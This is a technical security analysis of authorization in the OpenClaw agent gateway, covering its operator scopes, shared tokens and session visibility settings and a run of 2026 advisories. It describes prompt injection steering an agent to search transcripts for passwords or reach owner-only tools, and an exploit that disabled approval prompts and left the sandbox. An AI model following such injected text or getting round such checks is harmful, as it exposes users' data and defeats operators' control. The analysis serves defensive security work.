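Security researchers often report a missing object check as a vulnerability, under the name insecure direct object reference. OpenClaw closes many such reports without action. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* lists the kinds it declines, including these:

- An operator with ordinary read access can list, preview or read other people's sessions on a shared gateway.
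- The gateway lacks authorization for each user, where the report treats the session key as if it were a credential.
- Agents can read one another's sessions, or send one another messages, under the default settings.
- Users who don't trust one another can interfere with each other on one gateway.
- A prompt injection succeeds without getting past a policy, authentication or a sandbox.

OpenClaw's trust boundary surrounds the whole gateway, so a colleague who reads someone else's transcript has not crossed it. CVE-2026-35657 was different because one route did not enforce OpenClaw's existing rule that reading history required operator.read.

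The policy is consistent, and it's more honest than promising privacy that the software can't provide. But it leaves operators responsible for understanding the limits before they invite other people. A company that gives ten employees access to one gateway may reasonably assume that their conversations are private from one another. If they aren't, the employees' conversations are still exposed even when OpenClaw closes a report about the problem.

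### Scopes for sessions alone

OpenClaw has since added scopes that combine a method check with an object check. Its current documentation includes operator.sessions.read and operator.sessions.write among the scopes that an operator can approve for a device, but an earlier copy includes neither.

A caller with operator.sessions.read can read the sessions visible to it, including their history and live updates, but has no general read access to the gateway. Which sessions it can see depends on how people have shared them and, on a team gateway, on roles that can limit access to other people's sessions.

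The object check also covers files that an agent produced in a conversation. The gateway applies it whether the caller identifies the conversation by session key or by run ID, and checks again before returning the content. If the gateway checked only one kind of identifier, a caller could get around a restriction by using the other.

The older, broader scope, operator.read, allows access to saved documents with fewer checks. To open a document from a saved chat widget, a caller with operator.sessions.read must give both the document's identifier and a session key. The gateway then verifies that the document belongs to that session and that the caller can read it. A caller with operator.read needs only the identifier. OpenClaw has kept this behaviour, so for these callers the identifier still works much like a credential.

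Scopes control which methods a caller can use, and some methods also return less to callers with narrower scopes. If a caller with operator.sessions.read asks which tools a session can use, the gateway returns their names and some short descriptions, but leaves out configuration diagnostics and notices about MCP connections. A list of projects includes their locations on disk only for callers with operator.write.

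The operator.sessions.write scope includes operator.sessions.read and also lets a person start sessions, send messages in their own, and rename, pin, archive or restore them. Other people's sessions remain read-only, even shared ones. The scope doesn't allow anyone to delete a session or change who can see it. It also doesn't cover general tool invocation, which the company's scheduler needs.

An ownership check only works if callers can't assert ownership themselves. For example, when an agent stops during a task to ask a question, a person with operator.sessions.write may answer if the question came from their own run in their own session. The gateway determines this from its record of the run and ignores any session or run identifiers the caller supplies.

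These scopes are narrower than operator.read and operator.write but still fairly broad. A caller with operator.sessions.read can also see files in a session's workspace and the changes an agent has made to a project. An operator who intends to share only conversations may therefore share source code as well.

### Reading transcripts through an agent

A person can also get a transcript by asking an agent for it. OpenClaw gives agents tools that list sessions, search them and read their history. By default, an agent that has these tools and runs outside a sandbox can use them on every agent's sessions across the gateway, including other users' transcripts.

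Everyone who can message such an agent shares its authority to use tools. Someone without a gateway credential may therefore be able to obtain a colleague's conversation by messaging the agent over WhatsApp. A web page containing a prompt injection could make the agent search old sessions for passwords. In either case, the agent would be a confused deputy.

OpenClaw reduces this risk when it knows who is asking. If several people have contributed to an agent's current turn, the agent must specify which verified person each session tool call is for, and that person's authority determines which sessions the call can reach. Scheduled jobs don't act for a verified person and keep their existing access.

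The setting that controls the reach of these tools, tools.sessions.visibility, has four levels:

| Level | Sessions the agent can reach |
|---|---|
| self | Only the current session |
| tree | The current session and those it started; from an agent's main session, all of that agent's sessions |
| agent | All of the same agent's sessions |
| all | Every agent's sessions, subject to the rules for access between agents |

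OpenClaw introduced the setting after a report that agents could reach more sessions than some operators intended. According to OSV's *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback* (2026), the problem affected versions up to 2026.2.14 and mattered mainly when people who didn't fully trust one another shared an agent. The fix set the default to `tree`.

The default setting is now `all`. An upgrade note in the release notes for OpenClaw *v2026.9.2* warns people with several agents on one gateway that "omitted settings now let agents with session tools read and search other agents' conversations". Operators who relied on the narrower default would have to set it explicitly to keep it. When OpenClaw began requiring scopes in March, clients failed and users noticed immediately. The wider default causes no errors, so an operator who misses the note may never learn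 of the change.

The wider default lets agents read one another's work, so they can share a task without a person copying information between them. This matches OpenClaw's assumption that everyone on a gateway trusts everyone else, but it fits poorly with least privilege, because an agent that answers customers does not need to read the administrator's conversations.

An operator can restrict agents to their current session with this configuration:

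```json5
{
  tools: {
    sessions: { visibility: "self" },
    agentToAgent: { enabled: false },
  },
}
```

By default, sandboxing an agent similarly limits it to sessions in its own tree, but agents outside the sandbox can still read its transcripts.

The visibility setting works only if every session tool applies it. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026), an April advisory, reports that the session_status tool still bypassed the setting when it ran outside a sandbox. An agent blocked from reading a session with one tool could therefore have reached it with another. The HTTP history route had the same flaw.

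The history tool limits what it returns as well as which sessions it can read. It leaves out tool results unless the agent requests them, cuts long blocks of text at 4,000 characters and returns at most 80 KB of messages. It also redacts text that looks like a credential, even if an operator has turned off redaction for general logs. These limits reduce the damage from one call, but an agent can still read older messages by making more calls.

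Callers can also read session history through the tool-invocation endpoint, because its default deny list doesn't include the history-reading tool. An operator who wants to prevent this has to block that tool separately.

### What the office dashboard can read

Either of OpenClaw's read scopes gives the office dashboard more than the names, statuses and activity times it displays:

| Information | operator.read | operator.sessions.read |
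|---|---|---|
| Session names, status and activity | Yes | Yes |
| Session transcripts | Yes | Yes |
| Files and changes in session workspaces | Yes | Yes |
| Tools available in a session | Yes, with full diagnostics | Names and short descriptions |
| Gateway logs | Yes | No |
| Retained audit records of who ran what | Yes | No |

The first three rows cover only sessions that the dashboard is allowed to see, but any caller with operator.read can get the audit records for the whole gateway. OpenClaw does redact secrets in these records and replace some identifiers with pseudonyms.

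The company should choose operator.sessions.read because the dashboard doesn't need logs or audit records. It should also give the dashboard its own credential, for instance by pairing it as a device approved only for that scope. Someone who copies the credential from the office computer then can't run tools, send messages or change the configuration. They can still read every transcript visible to the dashboard, and those transcripts are the most sensitive data it can access.

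OpenClaw has no scope for listing sessions without reading them. A role that hid other people's sessions would protect their transcripts but also remove those sessions from the dashboard's list. The company could instead run a small program on the gateway's computer that holds the credential, fetches the session list and sends the screen only the three fields it needs. The program should accept no session keys or other instructions from the screen, or it could become a confused deputy itself. Someone who took over the office computer would then get only the information already on display.

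## OpenClaw's shared token as a full operator credential

A narrow credential protects the office dashboard only if the company keeps the gateway's shared token off the office computer. OpenClaw's gateway grants every default operator scope to any HTTP caller that presents the shared token or password, even if the caller requests fewer. OpenClaw lists six default scopes: operator.read, operator.write, operator.approvals, operator.pairing, operator.admin and operator.talk.secrets, which gives access to voice conversation settings, including any secrets in them.

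The rule covers tool invocation, session history and the endpoints that follow OpenAI's format. Requesting only operator.write in the header therefore doesn't make the company's scheduler safer, because the gateway still treats it as an administrator.

### Shared secrets and identity-bearing modes compared

OpenClaw handles the same header differently when it trusts something outside the gateway to have admitted the caller:

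| | Shared token or password | Identity-bearing modes |
|---|---|---|
| What the gateway knows | The caller has the secret | A trusted proxy identified the caller, or the request came through a private network |
| The header lists fewer scopes | The gateway ignores it and grants the full default set | The gateway grants only the listed scopes |
| The request has no header | Full default set | Full default set |
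| The caller counts as owner when invoking tools | Always | Unless the header leaves out operator.admin |

In the right-hand column, OpenClaw also includes gateways that require no credential, provided they are on a private network. The gateway doesn't identify callers in that mode, so any program on the network can get full rights by leaving out the header. A caller behind a proxy can do the same, so a proxy alone doesn't limit callers' rights. According to OpenClaw, a role limits such HTTP requests through a set of permissions that an administrator assigns to a person and that the gateway applies whatever the header contains.

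Roles do not restrict callers who have the shared token. A company that moves to a proxy should therefore retire the token, and OpenClaw now rejects configurations that combine the two. An operator can still keep a password for programs that run on the gateway's own computer and bypass the proxy. Anyone who obtains that password and can run a program there has full operator access, whatever their role.

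Requesting a narrower scope helps only if every route enforces it. OSV's *GHSA-4f8g-77mw-3rxc* (2026) describes plugin endpoints that could run with operator.write even when a proxy had declared only operator.read.

The present rule seems to date from the end of March 2026. *npm openclaw 2026.3.31-beta.1*, a set of release notes, lists two changes that together amount to it. One restored the default scopes to requests without a scope header, and the other made the gateway "ignore self-declared bearer scopes". Neither entry is explicit that a narrower header has no effect. The documentation packaged with version 2026.5.7 is clearer, and already treats the shared secret as trusted operator access to the whole gateway.

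### Why a header cannot contain a stolen secret

Someone who steals the shared token also controls the scope header, and can list whatever scopes the gateway asks for or simply leave the header out. Only a limit in the gateway's own records, attached to the credential, can restrict them. OpenClaw keeps several such limits for WebSocket connections. Let D be the scopes that an operator approved for the caller's paired device, and G the scopes that the configuration grants to the caller's verified identity. H is the set of scopes in the header, and R is the most that the caller's role allows. The effective scopes are then

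(D ∪ G) ∩ H ∩ R

The gateway combines the device's scopes with the identity's, then keeps only those that both the header and the role cover. Without a header, only the role limits the scopes, while an empty header removes them all. Broader scopes include narrower ones in this calculation.

The caller chooses only H, the scopes requested in the header, and H can only remove scopes. Suppose an operator has approved the dashboard's device for operator.sessions.read alone, and the dashboard requests that scope in its header. A thief who copies the credential and omits the header gains no additional scopes, because D, the set of scopes approved for the device, still contains only operator.sessions.read.

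For a program that has the shared token but no paired device, D and G are both empty, so the gateway has no record of what the client should be able to do. Its developers had to choose a default, and over HTTP they allow the client to do everything. They have allowed much less over WebSocket since March 2026, after several flaws in which the gateway relied on the client's own declaration.

### Scopes that clients gave themselves

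According to OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol*, WebSocket clients declare a role and scopes when they connect. This is a reasonable way to request access, but it becomes dangerous if the gateway treats the request as a grant.

OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (2026) describes an early case in which a client with the shared secret could present a self-signed device identity, request operator.admin and receive it before anyone had approved the pairing. The flaw affected versions 2026.2.22 to 2026.2.24. In version 2026.2.25, OpenClaw made the gateway require pairing first, with exceptions for some connections from the Control UI, its web interface.

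Clients could also connect with the shared token or password and no device identity. GCVE's *GHSA-RQPP-RJJ8-7WV8* (2026), which reprints OpenClaw's advisory on CVE-2026-22172, reports that the gateway let some backend programs that connected this way keep any scopes they declared, including operator.admin, although nothing on the server tied those scopes to the client. The flaw affected versions up to 2026.3.11. From version 2026.3.12, the gateway clears such scopes unless the connection comes from the Control UI, and OpenClaw added tests for clients without devices. That change probably explains the missing-scope errors that later led OpenClaw to restore operator.read for clients with a token but no paired device.

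The advisory rates the flaw as critical, and NVD's *CVE-2026-22172 Detail* (2026) lists a VulnCheck score of 9.4 out of 10. That rating looks odd today, because an attacker needed the shared secret to exploit the flaw, and the same secret now grants operator.admin over HTTP by design. In March the maintainers evidently meant to keep backend programs from using administrative functions even if they had the secret. That restriction protects much less now, although the tool deny list still blocks some administrative tools on the HTTP endpoint.

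The fix also left out callers who connected through a trusted proxy. OSV's *GHSA-g374-mggx-p6xc* (2026) records that the gateway still accepted their self-declared scopes in versions up to 2026.3.28, unless they used the Control UI. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.3.31. For proxy users of the Control UI, GitLab's *GHSA-qjpc-qf9m-xwmr* (2026) lists every version before 2026.5.18 as affected. Corgea's copy of that advisory describes a method much like February's, in which a restricted user presented a new, unpaired device and asked for more scopes.

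The three later fixes fit into a small grid:

| How the caller authenticated | Control UI | Other clients |
|---|---|---|
| Shared token or password | Trusted by design | CVE-2026-22172, fixed in 2026.3.12 |
| Trusted proxy | GHSA-qjpc-qf9m-xwmr, fixed in 2026.5.18 | GHSA-g374-mggx-p6xc, fixed in 2026.3.31 |

OpenClaw fixed these cases one at a time over about two months, much as it had fixed the model list before session history. A fourth advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-9hjh-fr4f-gxc4* (2026), describes how clients without administrative scopes could claim operator.admin through the gateway's reconnection process. A single rule that treated declared scopes only as an upper limit, wherever the connection came from, would have covered all these cases. The calculation above now follows that rule, and a session without a device contributes no scopes of its own.

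The two proxy flaws have lower scores than CVE-2026-22172, at 8.6 and 8.8, but they undermined least privilege more. People who connect through a proxy have their own identities, and an administrator may have deliberately given some of them very limited access. If they can become administrators simply by requesting administrator access, the proxy and roles fail to restrict them.

### How the Control UI gave away its token

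Until version 2026.1.29, a link could make the Control UI send its stored token to an attacker's server. *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), by depthfirst, the security company that found the flaw, explains how this worked. The Control UI accepted a new gateway address from the link, saved it and connected at once. Its opening message to any gateway included the token. Each step was harmless on its own, but the Control UI did not ask users whether they recognised the new address.

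The fix supplied that question. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) lists versions up to 2026.1.28 as affected and gives the flaw a severity of 8.8.

Most people run the gateway on their own computer, where an outsider can't connect to it directly, even with a valid token. Browsers restrict how a page on one site can use another site over HTTP, but they rely on a WebSocket server to check which site opened a connection. OpenClaw's server didn't make this check either, so a malicious page could use the victim's browser to connect to the gateway on the victim's machine.

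With the token, an attacker could read the victim's messages and any keys stored for other services, such as Stripe. depthfirst also used it to run commands on the victim's computer. OpenClaw asked the user to approve dangerous commands and could confine commands to a sandbox, but an operator could change both settings through the gateway, and the token carried the operator.admin and operator.approvals permissions. The researcher turned off the approval prompt, moved command execution out of the sandbox and ran a command, all within milliseconds of the page loading.

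The prompt and the sandbox restrict the agent but not an operator, and the token made the attacker an operator. Separation of privilege, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles, applies here. Under it, a mechanism that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key. If the Control UI had stored a token limited to operator.read, the same link would still have exposed the victim's conversations, but the attacker couldn't have used that token to turn off the prompt or leave the sandbox.

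People also use the Control UI to change settings, so it can't always be read-only. OpenClaw now lets a browser with limited access stay connected and request administrator rights, but someone who already has sufficient authority must approve the request. An owner working on the gateway's computer can still open the Control UI with full rights directly.

### Should one gateway have only one level of trust?

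The maintainers base their case on the OpenClaw gateway's purpose. OpenClaw describes operator scopes as "a control-plane guardrail inside one trusted Gateway operator domain", and anyone with the shared secret belongs to that domain. The same reasoning appears in advisories. For example, GitLab's *GHSA-hw9r-h9mr-4jff* (2026), which covers another scope flaw, excludes the HTTP endpoints for shared-secret callers because OpenClaw documents those endpoints as full operator surfaces.

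On this view, it would be misleading for the gateway to appear to honour a read-only header on the shared token. An operator might then give the token to a contractor, who could remove the restriction by deleting the header. The current rule at least makes clear what access the operator is handing over. This part of the argument is right, and OpenClaw's history with the header supports it.

That argument applies only to limits that the caller writes. OpenClaw already issues paired devices credentials whose limits are stored on the server, but it has no equally simple option for scripts that use HTTP. For the tool-invocation endpoint, it describes four options: a shared token, a shared password, a proxy, and open access on a private network. Small companies that want to give a scheduler less than full rights have to set up a proxy and a role, and many will use the shared token instead.

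PraisonAI, another framework for building agents, has a gateway that attaches scopes to individual tokens. The operator writes them into the configuration:

```yaml
gateway:
  auth:
    tokens:
      - token: "${DASHBOARD_TOKEN}"
        scopes: [read]
      - token: "${ADMIN_TOKEN}"
        scopes: [admin]
```

When a client connects, the gateway looks up the scopes for its token and checks them on each protected HTTP route and WebSocket action. It also filters what it sends out, so approval requests reach only clients with the approvals scope. A client that lacks a scope gets a 403 error that names the missing scope but gives no instructions. The gateway can limit a token without identifying its holder, and a client can't widen its rights by changing a header.

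PraisonAI's design also has weaknesses. Unless the operator configures scopes, every authenticated client receives all of them, so existing installations keep full-rights tokens until someone writes a policy. A development setting gives full rights to connections from the gateway's own computer. The read scope includes session transcripts, so it is no better for the office dashboard than OpenClaw's operator.sessions.read. The write scope lets a client send messages as the agent, and no scope is limited to a single tool, so the scheduler would still have too much access. PraisonAI also warns that the approvals scope effectively lets a client run commands remotely.

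Per-token scopes show that a bearer token need not carry full rights, but they don't make one gateway safe for people who distrust each other. Someone with permission to message an agent can still ask it to use its own access on their behalf. PraisonAI's tokens don't address that problem, but OpenClaw's documentation does by advising a separate gateway for each group.

Critics who want delegated credentials are often concerned with secrets other than the shared token. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem*, for example, is about the keys that an agent holds for outside services such as Gmail and GitHub. OpenClaw kept these keys in one plaintext file that every skill, or installable add-on, could read. In a campaign called ClawHavoc, attackers published malicious skills to steal that file. Researchers first found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill registry,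 and the count later passed 800, about a fifth of the registry.

Auth0 compares this to the years before OAuth, the standard that gives an app a limited token instead of a user's password. The company argues that an agent should request a separate, short-lived token for each service, so that a token for reading the calendar can't send email and a stolen one soon stops working. Auth0 acknowledges in the article that it sells a product that does this.

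ClawHavoc is good evidence that attackers target any store of broad credentials, but weaker evidence for Auth0's whole remedy. Auth0 promises each skill only the access it needs, but the commands in its article connect whole services, one at a time, and don't distinguish between skills. A malicious skill that can run Auth0's command-line tool could presumably still use it to search the user's mail, even without access to the token.

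The comparison applies fairly well to the gateway token, because several clients also share that one secret and each gets all the access it grants. For the company, this means both sides can be right. The shared token should carry full rights, since any claim that its rights are narrower would be false, and for the same reason the company shouldn't give it to the dashboard or the scheduler.

### Rotation, revocation and expiry

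An operator revokes the shared token by replacing its value in the gateway's configuration or environment. This locks out every client that uses the token, including legitimate ones. Operators tend to put off a change that breaks several programs at once, which leaves a stolen token usable for longer.

OSV's *GHSA-5h3f-885m-v22w* (2026) reports that WebSocket sessions opened with the old shared token stayed connected after an operator changed it, so an attacker who was already connected could keep their access. OpenClaw had fixed the equivalent problem for device tokens in version 2026.3.31-beta.1, before the shared-token advisory of 9 April.

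In a separate fault, the gateway's HTTP endpoints could keep accepting an old token for new requests after an operator had reloaded the secrets. GitLab's *CVE-2026-43585* lists the fault as affecting versions before 2026.4.15, with a severity of 8.1, and classes it partly as the use of a key past its expiry date. *npm openclaw 2026.4.15-beta.1* describes the fix, which covers the tool-invocation endpoint among others and makes the HTTP server look up the current token for each request, as the WebSocket route already did. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about cached checks applies here, since the gateway was checking requests against a stored token that was no longer current.

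Rotating the shared token doesn't undo what a thief did with it beforehand. Someone with full rights can pair their own device, which has a separate token, create scheduled jobs or change the configuration. depthfirst advised users who suspected a leak to rotate their tokens, which was the right first step, but an operator should also review the paired devices, jobs and settings. Keys that the agent held for outside services need replacing at those services. Deleting them from the gateway's files isn't enough, and Auth0 notes that OpenClaw left deleted API keys in backup files.

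Separate credentials make revocation easier. An operator can revoke one paired device's access in OpenClaw, or remove one token from PraisonAI's configuration, without affecting other clients. PraisonAI gives this as a reason to give each operator their own token.

Expiry helps when nobody notices the theft. A token that lasts an hour is of little use to someone who finds it in an old log or backup. Expiry would have done nothing against CVE-2026-25253, where the attacker needed only milliseconds. If a short-lived token carries full rights, the thief can also use it to create a longer-lived credential before it expires. Short lifetimes are therefore useful alongside narrow scopes but a poor replacement for them. They also require a component that issues new tokens automatically, and that component must hold a longer-lived secret. PraisonAI's configuration assigns scopes to a token but no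 expiry date.

Attackers also have reason to guess a secret that grants full rights. The gateway can limit failed attempts, but before version 2026.3.31-beta.1 a caller could evade the limit on WebSocket connections by adding a fake device token to each attempt. *npm openclaw 2026.3.31-beta.1* reports that the gateway now counts those attempts too. Even without the limit, a long random token is infeasible to guess, but a password chosen to be memorable may not be.

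### The dashboard's token leaks

If the company gave the office dashboard the shared token, someone could find it in the browser's history. According to Vulners' *GHSA-RCHV-X836-W7XP*, OpenClaw's macOS app used to put the shared token and password in the address it opened for the Control UI, and browsers commonly keep addresses in their history.

If a thief with the shared token can reach the gateway over the office network, the five checks that a request should face do little to stop them. The gateway accepts the token without identifying the sender. The effective scopes include operator.admin, so the request passes the method check, the session checks and the checks on arguments that require more authority. The resulting work runs with the same full rights, and the thief can approve a device of their own to use later. Some tools remain blocked over HTTP, but the thief can ask an agent to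 do the work instead.

The company learns of the theft a week later and replaces the token. The dashboard, the scheduler and the administrator's tools stop working until someone updates each of them, so the next morning's calendar entries may not arrive. The administrator then has to work out what the thief did, but can't use the token to identify the thief's actions because all three clients used the same one. The safest course is to remove every unrecognised device, inspect the scheduled jobs and compare the configuration with a backup. The company must then change every outside password and key that the gateway held.

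Suppose the company had paired the dashboard as a device with only operator.sessions.read, and the thief copied that credential instead. They can read the conversations visible to the dashboard for a week, along with the files in those sessions' workspaces. They can't run the calendar tool, approve a command or pair another device. If they reconnect and ask for broader scopes, the gateway creates a request that waits for approval. An administrator might discover the theft from that request, or might approve it without checking it carefully.

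Once the company finds out, it revokes one device. The scheduler and the administrator's tools keep working, and the theft of this credential gives the company no reason to suspect the gateway's settings. It still has to search the exposed conversations for passwords and keys and replace any it finds, which could take days. If an administrator ever pasted the gateway's shared token into one of those conversations and redaction missed it, the thief may have full rights, and the company has to do everything it would in the first case.

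## Limited callers that gained more authority inside OpenClaw

A narrow credential limits a thief only if the gateway enforces the credential's limits until the work is finished. Suppose a thief copies a credential that holds operator.write, the scope the company's scheduler needs. OpenClaw's API method for adding a scheduled job requires operator.admin, so the gateway refuses a direct call. Before version 2026.3.1, however, the thief could start an agent, which operator.write allows, and have the agent add the job. The gateway correctly checked the request to start the agent, but its own code then made the request to add the job with broader rights.

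This is Hardy's confused deputy inside a single program. OpenClaw fixed five cases of it between March and May 2026, two of them in more than one attempt:

| Flaw | Caller's authority | Path | Authority gained | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-32051 | operator.write | Agent run | Owner-only tools | 2026.3.1 |
| CVE-2026-35621 | operator.write | Chat command | Changing who may message the agent | 2026.3.24 |
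| GHSA-jf6w-m8jw-jfxc, then CVE-2026-35660 | operator.write | Reset command in a message to an agent | Resetting sessions | 2026.3.11, then 2026.3.23 |
| GHSA-qm2m-28pf-hgjw | Any gateway access | Plugin's web address | operator.admin | 2026.3.25 |
| CVE-2026-42429 | operator.read | Plugin's web address | operator.write | 2026.4.8 |
| CVE-2026-53814 | Webhook token | Agent run started by a webhook | The owner's tools | 2026.5.20 |

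A caller with the shared token gains little from these flaws, because that token already grants full rights over HTTP. The flaws matter to operators who have issued limited credentials and expect them to stay limited.

### Agent runs that reached the owner's tools

An agent's tools often connect back to the gateway as clients to get something they need, such as a list of jobs. Until February 2026 the code for these connections requested operator.admin, operator.approvals and operator.pairing every time, even to read a status. OSV's *OpenClaw's owner-only gateway tool access checks were incomplete* (2026) names this as one cause of a flaw that let people other than the owner reach restricted gateway actions by messaging an agent. The other cause was that the owner-only rule relied on tool names and did not cover every path.

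In version 2026.2.19, OpenClaw made each internal call request only the scope its method needs. Its tests check that waking an agent uses operator.write and that adding a job uses operator.admin. The change removes surplus authority from most calls, but the scope still depends on the method, not on who caused the call. A request to add a job carries operator.admin even when a limited caller triggers it, so only the tool's owner check can stop that caller.

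The developers first wrote that check into the cron and gateway tools separately. It raised an error if the sender was known not to be the owner, but passed if the calling code omitted the sender's status. Before the release, OpenClaw's *fix(security): centralize owner-only tool gating and scope maps* replaced it with a label on the tool and one shared function that enforces the label. A test gives the label to an invented tool and confirms that non-owners can't use it. A developer who adds a sensitive tool therefore has to label it, but doesn't have to write another check.

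The shared function still left a gap. OSV's *OpenClaw's authorization mismatch allowed write-scope agent runs to reach owner-only tools* (2026) describes CVE-2026-32051, which let clients with operator.write reach the gateway and cron tools by starting agent runs. The fix applied the owner check consistently during those runs and tightened the scopes assigned to tools. In code from later that month, which GCVE quotes, the owner status that tools depend on is now tied to a client's scopes, so an internal caller counts as the owner only if its scopes include operator.admin.

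OSV scores CVE-2026-32051 at 8.7 out of 10, assuming an attacker needs no privileges, although the flaw's description says operator.write is required. OSV's *OpenClaw's mutating internal ACP chat commands missed operator.admin scope enforcement* (2026) scores a related flaw at 7.1, using the same values except that an attacker needs low privileges. The lower score fits CVE-2026-32051 better.

### Chat commands that changed administrator settings

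People can control OpenClaw by typing slash commands. The /allowlist command changes who may message the agent privately or in groups. A client needs operator.admin to change the same settings through the config.patch method, but only operator.write to send a chat message.

GCVE traces how the command avoided the stricter requirement in CVE-2026-35621:

1. A client with operator.write calls chat.send and passes the scope check.
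2. The gateway turns the text into an internal message, marks its commands as authorized and attaches the client's scopes.
3. The command code sees the mark and accepts the sender, unless the operator has configured a stricter list of who may use commands.
4. The /allowlist code edits a copy of the configuration, validates it and writes it to disk.

The client's scopes were available at the last step, but the /allowlist code relied on the mark, which meant that the sender could use commands in general. That is much weaker than permission to change who can reach the agent. The fix requires operator.admin just before the write. OpenClaw also has a policy on which channels may change configuration, but the advisory warns against substituting that policy for the scope check.

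Other commands had already needed the same repair. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-26501* covers the /config command, which OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.3.7 by requiring operator.admin to change settings, while still letting operator.write view them. OpenClaw then fixed commands for the Agent Client Protocol in 2026.3.22 and /allowlist in 2026.3.24. A similar route to the voice settings remained available until 2026.3.28, according to GCVE. The second report on /allowlist had advised the developers to audit all commands that change something, and doing so would probably have shortened this series of fixes.

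The repair left a gap because the function that the report recommended for the check, which other commands already used, applies only to internal channels. GCVE describes a later flaw in which a chat.send request could inherit an external route, for instance from a conversation on a messaging service. The gateway then treated the command as external, and the checks for operator.admin and operator.approvals could fail to apply even though the request still carried its limited scopes. A scope check that depends on a message's origin is therefore unreliable if the gateway can record that origin incorrectly. OpenClaw fixed this flaw in 2026.5.18.

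OpenClaw's maintainers rated several of these flaws medium severity because the attacker must already have an authenticated client with operator.write. That client can do a lot of harm without administrator settings, but changing those settings gives the attacker persistence. A thief who adds their own messaging account to the allow list can still talk to the agent after the operator revokes the stolen credential.

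### Session resets and three separate fixes

A reset archives a session's transcript and starts a new conversation under the same key. The sessions.reset method requires operator.admin, but a client with only operator.write could run the same reset code by sending /new or /reset in a message through the agent method. GCVE attributes this to scope checks that covered only the method the client had called.

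In version 2026.3.11, OpenClaw moved the reset code into a shared service. The sessions.reset method still required operator.admin, but chat commands called the service directly, so limited callers who could no longer reach the method could still reset a conversation. The developers may have seen resetting one's own conversation as a normal part of chatting, which is reasonable. However, the client could also supply a session key and so choose someone else's conversation to reset.

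GCVE records that version 2026.3.23 contained the second fix. The agent method now rejects both commands from callers without operator.admin before it reaches the reset code, and a regression test (which checks that a repaired fault has not returned) covers this behavior. But chat.send led to the same reset. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-32062* (2026) lists that route as open up to version 2026.3.24 and fixed in 2026.3.28.

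A check inside the shared reset code would have covered both routes. Every function between the original caller and that code would have to pass along the caller's scopes, and any reset that the gateway initiates itself would need an explicit authority. This is more work for developers, but a caller they overlooked would cause an error instead of silently bypassing the check.

### Plugin routes that created their own scopes

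An OpenClaw plugin can add its own web routes to the gateway. The gateway authenticates callers on some of these routes, and the plugin authenticates them on others, because an outside service that sends notifications has no gateway credential. Plugins can also start and manage sub-agents through the gateway's methods, which expect a client with scopes.

OpenClaw 2026.3.7 created a made-up client for sub-agent calls from plugins, so every such call ran as an operator with `operator.admin`, `operator.approvals` and `operator.pairing`. GCVE rates this as critical because a request from the internet with no gateway credential could lead a plugin to delete sessions, read their data or run agents.

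OpenClaw's *fix(gateway): propagate real gateway client into plugin subagent runtime* changed this in version 2026.3.11. Routes that authenticate their own callers got operator.write. Routes behind the gateway's authentication kept all three administrative scopes, so a caller who had only operator.read could become an administrator through a plugin. The fix treated authentication as authorization. Its new test for plugin routes sent an unauthenticated request and confirmed that the plugin couldn't delete a session, but it did not try an authenticated caller with limited scopes.

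That remaining gap is GHSA-qm2m-28pf-hgjw (CVE-2026-35669). GCVE reports that version 2026.3.25 stopped granting operator.admin to every caller and kept callers within their scopes. Plugin routes could still widen a proxy's operator.read to operator.write until version 2026.4.8 fixed that flaw (CVE-2026-42429).

Each fix narrowed the invented client's scopes, but they still didn't reliably come from the caller. Any fixed, non-empty set of scopes will always be too broad for some caller. When a plugin request has no scope header, OpenClaw still starts it at operator.write and then applies the limit set by the caller's role, so a person with a read-only role gets operator.read.

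### A webhook run with the owner's token

A webhook is an HTTP request that an outside service sends when something happens, such as an email arriving. OpenClaw can start an agent run when it receives one. The service authenticates with a hook token, which is separate from the gateway's shared token and should permit much less.

Some runs use a command-line agent, such as Claude CLI, that OpenClaw starts as a separate process. The agent reaches OpenClaw's tools through a local MCP connection, using another bearer token. According to SecureLayer7's *openclaw Hook-Triggered CLI Privilege Escalation to Owner MCP Scope*, runs started by webhooks received the same token as the owner's interactive sessions. Anyone with the hook token could therefore have an agent use owner-only tools. The report's demonstration created persistent scheduled jobs.

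An owner check on each tool would not have prevented CVE-2026-53814, because the token it checked belonged to the owner. The fault occurred earlier, when the gateway gave the new process that token instead of one limited to what webhooks may do. GCVE lists version 2026.5.20 as the first stable release with a fix and advises operators to turn webhooks off if they don't use them.

An attacker may also have been able to exploit the flaw without stealing the hook token. If the webhook passes an email to the agent, the sender controls part of the agent's input and could have used prompt injection to reach the owner's tools.

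### One table of scopes, and arguments that change them

The 2026.2.19 release put the scope for each method in one central table. OpenClaw already had lists of methods for each scope, but only the code that checked incoming requests could use them. Moving the lists to a shared file let the code that makes internal calls use them too, so the two pieces of code could no longer apply different scopes to the same method.

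The gateway denies access to a method missing from the table by default. An outside caller needs operator.admin to use it. An agent's tool that calls it sends no scopes, so the gateway refuses the call. Because administrators can still reach an unclassified method, OpenClaw also has tests that fail if any core method the gateway exposes lacks a classification.

One scope per method is too coarse when the arguments change what the method does. For these methods, OpenClaw now works out the required scope from the arguments before it dispatches the request, that is, before it passes the request to the code that carries it out:

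| Method | Ordinary requirement | Requirement with other arguments |
|---|---|---|
| agent | operator.write | operator.admin for a reset command |
| sessions.delete | operator.write for an archived session | operator.admin for other deletions |
| node.invoke | operator.write | operator.admin to relay browser control or list a node's folders |
| talk.config | operator.read | operator.talk.secrets as well, if the request asks for secrets |

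The sessions.delete row shows the advantage over a single scope. If everything required operator.admin, someone who tidies up old sessions would need full rights, but if everything required only operator.write, that person could delete a conversation in use.

This step has to interpret the arguments the same way as the code that later acts on them. If a request to move a session to another machine has a malformed target, OpenClaw requires only operator.write, so that the later code can return a precise error message. That is safe as long as the later code rejects every target that this step treats as malformed. If it accepts one, the request could run with the lower scope.

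Some requirements depend on stored records, so the gateway can't settle them from the request alone. When a caller asks to approve a node, the approval code has to look up which commands the node declared. The caller needs operator.pairing to approve a node that offers no commands. If the node offers ordinary commands, the caller also needs operator.write, and if the node can run system commands, the caller also needs operator.admin. The chat command for changing configuration is another exception, because chat.send requires operator.write and a later check requires operator.admin.

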